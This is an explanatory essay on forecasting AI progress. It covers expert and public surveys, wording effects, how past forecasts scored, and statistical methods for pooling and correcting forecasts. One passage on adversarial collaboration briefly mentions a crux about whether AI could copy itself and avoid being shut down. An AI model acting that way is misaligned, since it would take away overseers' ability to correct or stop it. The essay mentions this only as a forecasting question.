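AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes its methods in an *FAQ* on the AI Impacts blog. Her team wrote to everyone who had published at six leading venues and whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. The team also paid respondents and sent many reminders.

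About 15% of those contacted took part, which Grace considers normal or high for a survey of this kind. Women were about two-thirds as likely to answer as the average researcher, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely. Those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than the others, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates. A bigger worry is that knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting them. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but she argues that governments have to act on some view of the future, and without forecasts would rely on the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

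The Forecasting Research Institute compares researchers with people who are known to forecast well. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, asks the same people new questions each month. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Most of the public group had participated actively in earlier research, so they may think about forecasting more than most Americans do, and this difference could remain after the institute reweights their answers to match the US population.

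*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

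### LEAP's 2026 forecasts

In April and May 2026 LEAP's panellists answered questions about a broad automation milestone, which the institute calls AGI. It requires an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The results appeared in June in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

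| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the automation milestone, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not given |
| First 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The dates in the first row are conditional on the milestone coming before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Under that condition, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all of these median views would therefore give it a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the condition and makes the forecast sound about eight years earlier than it is.

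The time-horizon forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to what the panel had expected for the end of December.

The panel could have done better by extending a trend. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every 196 days, METR's long-run rate for the 50% horizon, it would have reached 3.7 hours by the end of the year. At the faster rate since 2023, it would have reached 5.8 hours. The median expert forecast was lower than both. The experts' median forecast of eight hours by 2030 implies an even sharper slowdown, with the horizon doubling about every 29 to 39 months after 2026. Models may already have passed eight hours, since Naam's conversion from other benchmarks put the best models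 of September 2026 at 26.7 hours.

### Anthropic's poll of its staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared Anthropic's own staff with US adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about what would come next:

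| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

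The 39% in the first row is the share of people who expect such a discovery, which could be far from the probability the public gives it. If every adult thought the chance was 45%, the share who "expect" it would be zero. Answers about people's own work also depend on their jobs. An AI company employs many programmers, whose work AI already does well, while the wider public includes nurses and roofers, so part of the gap would remain even if everyone agreed about future AI.

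The Korean summary also reports US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the median adult and 17.1% for the median member of staff. Sacher and colleagues calculated these rates by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy, so the figures depend on the model as well as on the answers. Differences in how much time people think AI saves contributed most to the gap.

### How wording changes the answers

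Some respondents to the AI Impacts surveys name the year by which an event has a given chance of happening, such as 50%. Others give the probability that it happens within a stated number of years. People who give probabilities tend to imply later dates, though both methods would produce the same curve if people held firm views. A hypothetical respondent might say that an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, but give it only 35% if asked directly about the next 20 years. A forecaster who compares two surveys that use different methods could easily think opinion has shifted when only the wording of the question has changed.

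Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a much bigger difference. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimate when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But *Thousand Authors*, a set of university slides about the survey, gives the 2023 median dates as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Perhaps respondents asked about occupations think of jobs that seem hard to automate, such as surgeon or priest, while those asked about tasks think of things machines are already getting better at.

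Both dates had also moved a long way since the 2022 survey, only fourteen months earlier, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions, with moderate confidence, and showing the range of individual answers in reports, with much more confidence. Combining the questions would change the headline figure considerably. If the people asked about occupations gave a 20% chance (an invented figure) by 2047, an equal mix of the two groups would give 35% by that date, instead of the 50% from the tasks question alone.

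LEAP's first report contained a subtler error. It stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. But the institute had asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description of events.

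Panellists with very different beliefs can forecast the same share of the panel choosing "rapid". Suppose one panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 77% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 77% + 0.9 × 17%, or 23%. A second panellist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance but expects shares of 65% and 5% also arrives at 23%. Readers therefore can't derive a probability of rapid progress from the published figure. At least one panellist also admitted misreading the question.

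After two readers noticed the problem, the institute corrected the wording of its report. It defended asking panellists to predict the panel's vote, because the votes can be counted in 2030 and the forecasts scored, even though people may disagree about whether progress was rapid. One of the readers suggested asking panellists first for their own probabilities and then for a prediction of the vote. The error affected one of 18 questions, and the critics accepted that most of the report was intact, though that question was among the few about AI progress in general. They also complained that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, which left no suitable option for panellists who expected less.

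LEAP's 2026 question about the automation milestone avoids the first mistake, because the answer is a probability. But it is still the probability that more than half of the panel agrees the milestone has been reached, and that agreement could come years after the milestone is reached. A footnote to the institute's post also describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main text.

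A summary can mislead even when its numbers are right. In February 2026 the institute wrote that superforecasters were the "most bullish" group about automated forecasting. Their median date for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of those superforecasters thought an early AI win would mean little. The human score dates from 2024, and the test includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, on which AI has better access to data. Testers also enter several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually beat the human score by luck.

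Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a reason to play down AI's progress at forecasting. Its objection is still a good one, because Good Judgment quotes the superforecasters' own reasons. Readers can use the 2028 date as it stands to predict when AI will get a certain score on ForecastBench, but they also need to read those reasons to judge when AI will give better advice about a war or an election.

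### How the forecasts scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included some of the first AI forecasts to resolve. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that later happened, and experts in the field gave 24.6%. One of these outcomes was an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

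These averages cover only outcomes that happened, so they can't alone show that either group was biased. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of 40 outcomes will see about four happen, and the average probability for those four will be 10%. The measure also favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. Finding a bias requires also counting the outcomes that didn't happen, or looking at forecasts of quantities, which can be too high or too low.

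Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, has forecasts of that kind. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared his own forecasts and other people's with what happened over 18 months. FrontierMath, in the first row, is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
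|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
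| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He did better on the time horizon, with a forecast of six hours by the end of 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less.

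All five forecasts were too low, but the misses are not independent evidence. If each forecast had an even chance of being too low, independently of the others, all five would be too low 1 time in 32. In early 2025, however, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. Anyone who did that would be wrong in the same direction on nearly every benchmark, whichever trend continued. The case for a real bias is stronger because superforecasters had also been too low in 2022, and the whole panel was too low again in spring 2026, when the faster trend was two years old.

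Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Williams reported that in November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer.

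A median of 2054 doesn't rule out success in 2026. If the researchers had assumed the same small probability each year, they would have given it about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd did no better, giving it 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

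The LEAP experts' forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 looks much better. Because the event happened, its squared error is 0.16. But the score doesn't depend on how long before the deadline the event came, which was 14 years, so the experts can score well on this question and still have been badly wrong about the date.

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he judged that they were right. The economy was easier to forecast than the benchmarks because it usually carries on much as before. Forecasters disagree more sharply about the next few years, and it is too early to tell who is right. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, well below the 6.8% that the past trend implied. Dario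 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

Company revenue falls between the two kinds of question. Superforecasters' revenue forecasts were too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, an estimate later revised to about 75%. Revenue, however, ran ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

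### Correcting a group's forecasts

If a panel has repeatedly predicted that benchmark results would come later than they did, a forecaster can move the panel's next benchmark forecast earlier. Suppose results the panel expected in four years have usually come in two. If it now expects a model to reach 90% on a new benchmark in six years, three years is a better starting point. This adjustment requires a track record covering many benchmarks and more than one time period.

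The panel may already have made the correction. Todd thinks he gave too little weight to the faster trend and did not appreciate that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Halving the timelines in his later forecasts would correct for the same mistakes twice.

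A correction based on benchmark forecasts is harder to justify for an economic milestone. Suppose a panel gives the self-supporting agent a 10% chance by the end of 2028, and the panel's record on benchmarks suggests tripling the odds. The 10% might combine a 40% chance that models will have the necessary skill by then with a 25% chance that, if they do, some agent will find enough customers, keep its accounts open and cover its costs for a year. Only the skill estimate resembles a benchmark forecast. Tripling its odds raises it from 40% to 67% and the overall forecast to 17% (0.67 × 0.25), whereas tripling the odds of the whole forecast would give 25%.

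These figures are invented, but the record supports treating the parts differently. Forecasters whose FrontierMath predictions were years too late were about right on GDP and employment. The second part could even need correcting downwards, if forecasters impressed by new models tend to overlook refunds, rent and platforms that block bots. Nobody has yet scored enough forecasts about AI-run businesses to know.

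### Insiders

People who work at AI companies may have used models that outsiders haven't seen, which might help them forecast better. They also have reasons to sound optimistic, because a company that seems close to a breakthrough attracts investors and staff more easily. And people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, so sincere employees would be more optimistic than the public even if they had learned nothing on the job.

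The record of company leaders depends on how one scores it. Todd found that leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly. Things they predicted within six months mostly happened in six to 18 months. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marked only the Olympiad gold medal as correct among the five predictions it had settled by September 2026. The four misses included predictions for 2025 by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, who predicted that AI would write 90% of code.

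Both can be right, because the anonymous site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and marks a prediction as missed even if it comes true a month late. For someone choosing between dates, a leader who is a year too early is still a better guide than a survey 28 years too late. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The end of 2027 was then three years away, and multiplying that by Todd's factor of up to three gives a date as late as the start of 2034, though his rule comes from much shorter forecasts and may not apply to this one.

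Working in the AI industry doesn't by itself seem to produce such early dates. LEAP's first three surveys compared computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the panel could have missed a difference between staff at those companies and other respondents.

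The optimism of Anthropic's staff should move a forecast only slightly. Suppose 91% of them would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 if one is coming, and 80% would even if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.14, which raises a 50% prior to 53%. Their reports about their own work could be stronger evidence, because outsiders can check them. More than half of the staff say AI cuts the time needed for a suitable task to a quarter or less. That may be true of people with the best tools and plenty of practice, but the developers in METR's first trial also believed that AI was saving them time, when measurements showed that it was slowing them down.

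## Combining expert judgement with base rates

In June 2026, Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts for a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep going without any humans. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median was fifty years. A planner could average the two forecasts, or start from how long comparable technologies have taken and treat both forecasts as evidence. The two methods can give results that differ severalfold, even with the same inputs.

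### Ten years or fifty

Lee argues mainly from robots he has written about. Six years earlier, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee suspects that engineering work, maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread. He makes a similar point about Waymo's self-driving cars, which handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago. It proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%.

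Robots that could replace people would have to be far better than today's. Lee doubts that any robot hand comes close to a human one, with its many touch sensors and fine control. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Once a good prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. Unwritten know-how is another obstacle. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

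Cotra thinks weak AI limits robots more than weak hardware does, as she believes it did with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robots more useful. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she would extrapolate a clear production trend as people do for solar panels and batteries. She also expects strong financial pressure to automate chip production, because AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Developers could train AI on the unwritten know-how, and a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. In January Cotra added that the AI industry is lightly regulated and adopts new technology quickly. If its suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could take over the suppliers' work themselves.

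Cotra also takes seriously a route that needs few robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks such technology might take decades to develop. Cotra's predictions for 2026 reflect her openness to sudden advances. She gave a 2.5% chance that a self-sufficient AI population would exist by the end of the year. She mainly imagined AI overtaking the best human experts, then finding a way to run industry with the 10,000 or so humanoid robots in production and other existing machines.

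If production starts at 10,000 humanoid robots a year and doubles every year, the total built passes 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13, and a billion after nearly 17. Whether AI needs ten million robots or a billion therefore changes the date by less than seven years. Most of the forty-year gap must come from disagreement about whether such a trend has begun and how long each robot lasts. If robots break down after a week, keeping 10 million of them working takes 520 million repairs a year.

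### Averages, odds and extremizing

The simplest way to combine two forecasts is to average their probabilities. Suppose the base rate for the self-supporting agent implies an 8% chance by some deadline, and an expert estimates 40%. The average is 24%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. An 8% chance is odds of 0.087 and a 40% chance is odds of 0.667, so the geometric mean is odds of 0.24, or a probability of 19%.

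Some forecasters then extremize the result, which means pushing it further from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 0.24 become 0.12, and the probability falls from 19% to 11%.

| Method | 8% and 40% | 2% and 50% | 60% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 24% | 26% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 19% | 12.5% | 71% |
| Geometric mean, extremized by 1.5 | 11% | 5% | 79% |

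The middle column resembles Cotra and Lee's forecasts for the next ten years, assuming Lee would give about 2% to a period he finds implausibly early. The geometric mean is less than half the average because a forecast near zero lowers it sharply.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that the average and the geometric mean of two probabilities always fall on the same side of 50%. The choice between them therefore doesn't matter to someone who acts only when an event is more likely than not. But a regulator who acts at 15% would respond to the 24% and the 19% in the first column, but not to the 11%.

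The right formula depends on how the forecasts are related. Averaging is correct when each forecast describes a different case and only one case applies. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge" that might mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the chance of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both meanings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%. Cotra and Lee's disagreement is partly like this. A reader might think that Cotra's 50% is right if brains are the bottleneck, that the 2% is right if bodies are, and that the two cases are equally likely. That reader should forecast 26%.

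Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have different evidence about the same case. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown. By Laplace's rule, an expert who has seen one flip come up heads gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next flip. If two experts saw the same flip, 2/3 is also the right combined forecast. If they saw different flips and both were heads, the right forecast is 3/4, but any kind of average still gives 2/3.

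Forecasters often avoid confident predictions because they know others may have information they lack. Averaging their forecasts preserves that caution, even though the group knows more than any member. Two 2014 studies of forecasting tournaments, one led by Jonathan Baron and the other by Ville Satopää, found that extremizing the pooled forecasts, which means moving them closer to 0 or 1, improved them. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows mathematically that when forecasters know different amounts, a pooled forecast needs extremizing more often than not, but that extremizing can also make it worse.

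With more than two forecasts, the median is another option. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled thirty forecasts per question and found that the median generally beat the mean, probably because a few outliers affect it less. For forecasts of 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 90%, the mean is 25% and the median is 10%.

### When extremizing goes wrong

The right amount of extremizing can vary fourfold with how two forecasts came about. Tammet and colleagues worked out the best power for several cases in which both forecasters start from 50%:

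| How the two forecasts arose | Best power for the geometric mean |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence, correctly judged | 2 |
| The same evidence | 1 (no extremizing) |
| Independent evidence, but both give odds of 4 when 16 is justified | 4 |
| One shared observation, plus a separate one each | 1.2, though errors remain |

Errors remain in the last case because no single power suits every combination of shared and separate observations. In one simulation with independent evidence, someone who bet according to the average would typically finish 100 rounds with about 1/478 as much money as someone who used the correct formula.

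*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) therefore recommends little extremizing for a team that works closely together and a lot for very different sources. Cotra and Lee fall between the two. They have different professional backgrounds, but both had read or at least skimmed the same essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks on how hard it is to match human hands. An expert's forecast and a base rate usually share much more information, because the expert knows the historical record too. This overlap makes the 11% in the example hard to justify.

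For rare events, pushing a forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 8%, and each finds independent evidence that raises the probability to 20%. The combined forecast should be higher than 20%, because both found reasons to go up. The right formula multiplies their odds and divides by the base-rate odds, so that the base rate counts only once, which gives 42%. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5, which pushes the forecast away from 50%, gives 11% and discards most of the forecasters' evidence.

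Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, avoid this by extremizing, which means moving the average away from the prior. They study forecasts of quantities and assume each extra expert's information adds less than the last. With two experts, averaging then achieves at least 71% of the improvement over the prior that someone with both experts' information could achieve. Extremizing raises this guarantee to 76%. However, no fixed amount of extremizing works well both for experts who know the same things and for experts whose information is independent.

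### Correcting an intuition toward the reference class

Extremizing makes a group's forecast bolder, but a single person's intuition often needs the opposite treatment. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a correction for this. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds out how its cases turned out, and makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the new case. They then judge how predictable such outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 1, ideally from how closely past forecasts tracked results, and apply this formula:

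corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (intuition − class average)

Suppose, using invented figures, that similar technologies took a median of 30 years and an expert guesses 5. If predictability is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 30 + 0.5 × (5 − 30), or 17.5 years. At 0.2 it is 25 years, and at 0.8 it is 10. If experts' guesses about such technologies have been unrelated to the results, predictability is 0, and the forecaster should ignore the guess and estimate 30 years.

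The result also depends on the scale. Waiting times are often better compared as ratios, since the difference between 5 and 10 years matters more than the difference between 45 and 50. If the forecaster moves halfway on a logarithmic scale, the corrected estimate is about 12 years.

If we use the same invented class for Cotra's forecast of ten years and Lee's of fifty, the original formula gives 20 and 40 years, which halves the gap between them. But Lee's forecast is already based on the slow spread of delivery robots and self-driving cars, so if the reference class also includes those technologies, moving his forecast toward it counts them twice. The method also can't fix a bias that runs in one direction. Forecasters have mostly predicted benchmark results later than they occurred, and moving their dates toward a class of slow technologies would have made the errors larger.

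### The base rate as a prior

A forecaster can use the base rate as a prior and the expert's arguments as evidence, instead of averaging the base rate with the expert's forecast. The forecaster first needs to find out what prior the expert used. Suppose the base rate is 8% and the expert forecasts 40%. If the expert also started from 8% and had evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.7, the 40% already includes the base rate, and a forecaster who accepts that evidence should also forecast 40%. Averaging the two numbers counts the base rate twice and gives 24%, which is equivalent to cutting the likelihood ratio to 3.6 for no reason.

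Suppose instead that the expert never considered the base rate, started from 50%, and came down to 40% after looking at current agents. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, so it slightly favours failure, and applying it to the 8% prior gives 5.5%. An expert's estimate of 40% can therefore justify a forecast of either 40% or 5.5%, depending on how the expert reached it. Averaging the estimate with the prior gives 24%, which is wrong in both cases.

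Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, discuss a patient called Jane who consults two doctors about a disease that affects 15% of people. If a test is 80% accurate and Jane's result is positive, she has a 41% chance of having the disease, though many people would say 80%. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy is also positive, the correct chance is 74%. Whether Jane can get that number from the doctors' separate forecasts depends on how each used the base rate:

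| How far the doctors use the base rate | Each doctor says | Average | Multiplying their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 41% | 41% | 33% |
| Halfway | 63% | 63% | 74% |
| Not at all | 80% | 80% | 94% |

Multiplying the odds gives the right answer in the second row because each doctor includes half of the base rate (the square root of its odds), so together they count it once. In the first row they count it twice. If Jane doesn't know the base rate, and so can't correct for the double counting, two doctors who make the same moderate mistake can be more useful to her than two who reason perfectly.

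When Kong and colleagues collected predictions from people, some ignored the base rate, some used it correctly, and others reported only the base rate. Over the whole sample, a simple average beat the formulas meant to balance the base rate against the experts' own evidence. An average is a reasonable fallback when nobody can ask the experts how they reached their numbers. Cotra and Lee explained their reasoning at length, so a reader can do better by judging each argument. For example, Lee's example of delivery robots belongs in the base rate, while Cotra's point about the demand for chips is evidence that this case might go faster.

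### Adversarial collaboration

Another approach is to bring together people who disagree and ask them to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and 11 sceptics. All of the concerned participants were experts in the field, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

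The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

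One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theory, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But the institute expected that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

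Even a good question may settle little of a disagreement between forecasters, as an invented example shows. One forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance, and another gives it 5%. The first thinks there is a 40% chance that robot production will boom by 2029, and would move to 65% on the milestone if it does and 40% if it doesn't. The second gives the boom a 10% chance, and would move to 23% if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. Both would update, but the 45-point gap between them would shrink only to 42 points with a boom and 37 without one. As the institute points out, if one question could settle most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

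*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, didn't materially move either side. Researchers who have worked with scientific rivals report more change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their rival had updated their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. But those projects usually produced new data, while a debate about 2100 has to rely mostly on arguments both sides have already heard.

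Readers of the institute's summary drew different conclusions. One argued that people who predict a break with history must rely on theory, because the historical record favours those who expect past trends to continue. Another agreed, but said that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, so it counts strongly against an argument if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. The superforecasters' resistance is evidence, but it should count for somewhat less here because their record on AI is weaker than their general record.

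### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking first for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then named events that would change this number and estimated by how much. The answers form a tree whose branches show how earlier events affect the final probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters rated how much they would update on each answer.

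A question's "value of information" is the size of the update a forecaster expects to make, taking into account how likely each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues also express it as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether the final event will happen. One way to calculate such a percentage uses the Brier score. A forecaster who gives the self-supporting agent a 10% chance expects a squared error of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Suppose a new year-long business trial has a 20% chance of making a profit, which would raise the forecast to 30%, while a loss would lower it to 5%. The expected error after the trial is 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475, or 0.08, so the trial resolves 11% of the uncertainty. The table compares it with two other invented questions:

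| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the year-long trial make a profit? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| Does a company prove next week that its agent has paid its own way for a year? | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| Does a popular benchmark score beat its trend? | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.1% |

The second question would produce a huge update but probably never will, and the third will certainly have an answer that hardly matters.

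McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best popular question scored 0.28%. The exact ratios are unreliable because only eight people rated most questions, sometimes in under a minute each. Popular questions also tend to be interesting for their own sake, and nobody chose these ones to predict extinction.

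### Indicators named in advance

Asked what they would watch over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee named several indicators but few thresholds. The last column of the table turns their answers into questions that someone could settle at the end of 2028, using invented numbers:

| Indicator | What they said | A version that could be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoid robots | Lee would take a rapid rise as a sign he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing | Manufacturers ship at least 500,000 in 2028 |
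| Hands | Cotra wants a graph of their progress, and to know whether $100 million could buy a great one | A robot hand assembles unfamiliar electronics as fast as a person |
| Cost and repairability | Lee would move his date earlier if these improved faster than he expected | A humanoid robot costs under $20,000 and runs for 2,000 hours between factory repairs |
| General-purpose control | Cotra would move her date later if robots got no better at handling small surprises | One model completes 80% of a set of new household tasks |
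| Automation of chip production | Cotra expects robots to take over more tasks at TSMC and elsewhere | Human working hours per chip fall by half from 2026 |

Lee pointed out that a robot's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. A forecaster who watched only for better hands might therefore miss more important progress in cost or reliability.

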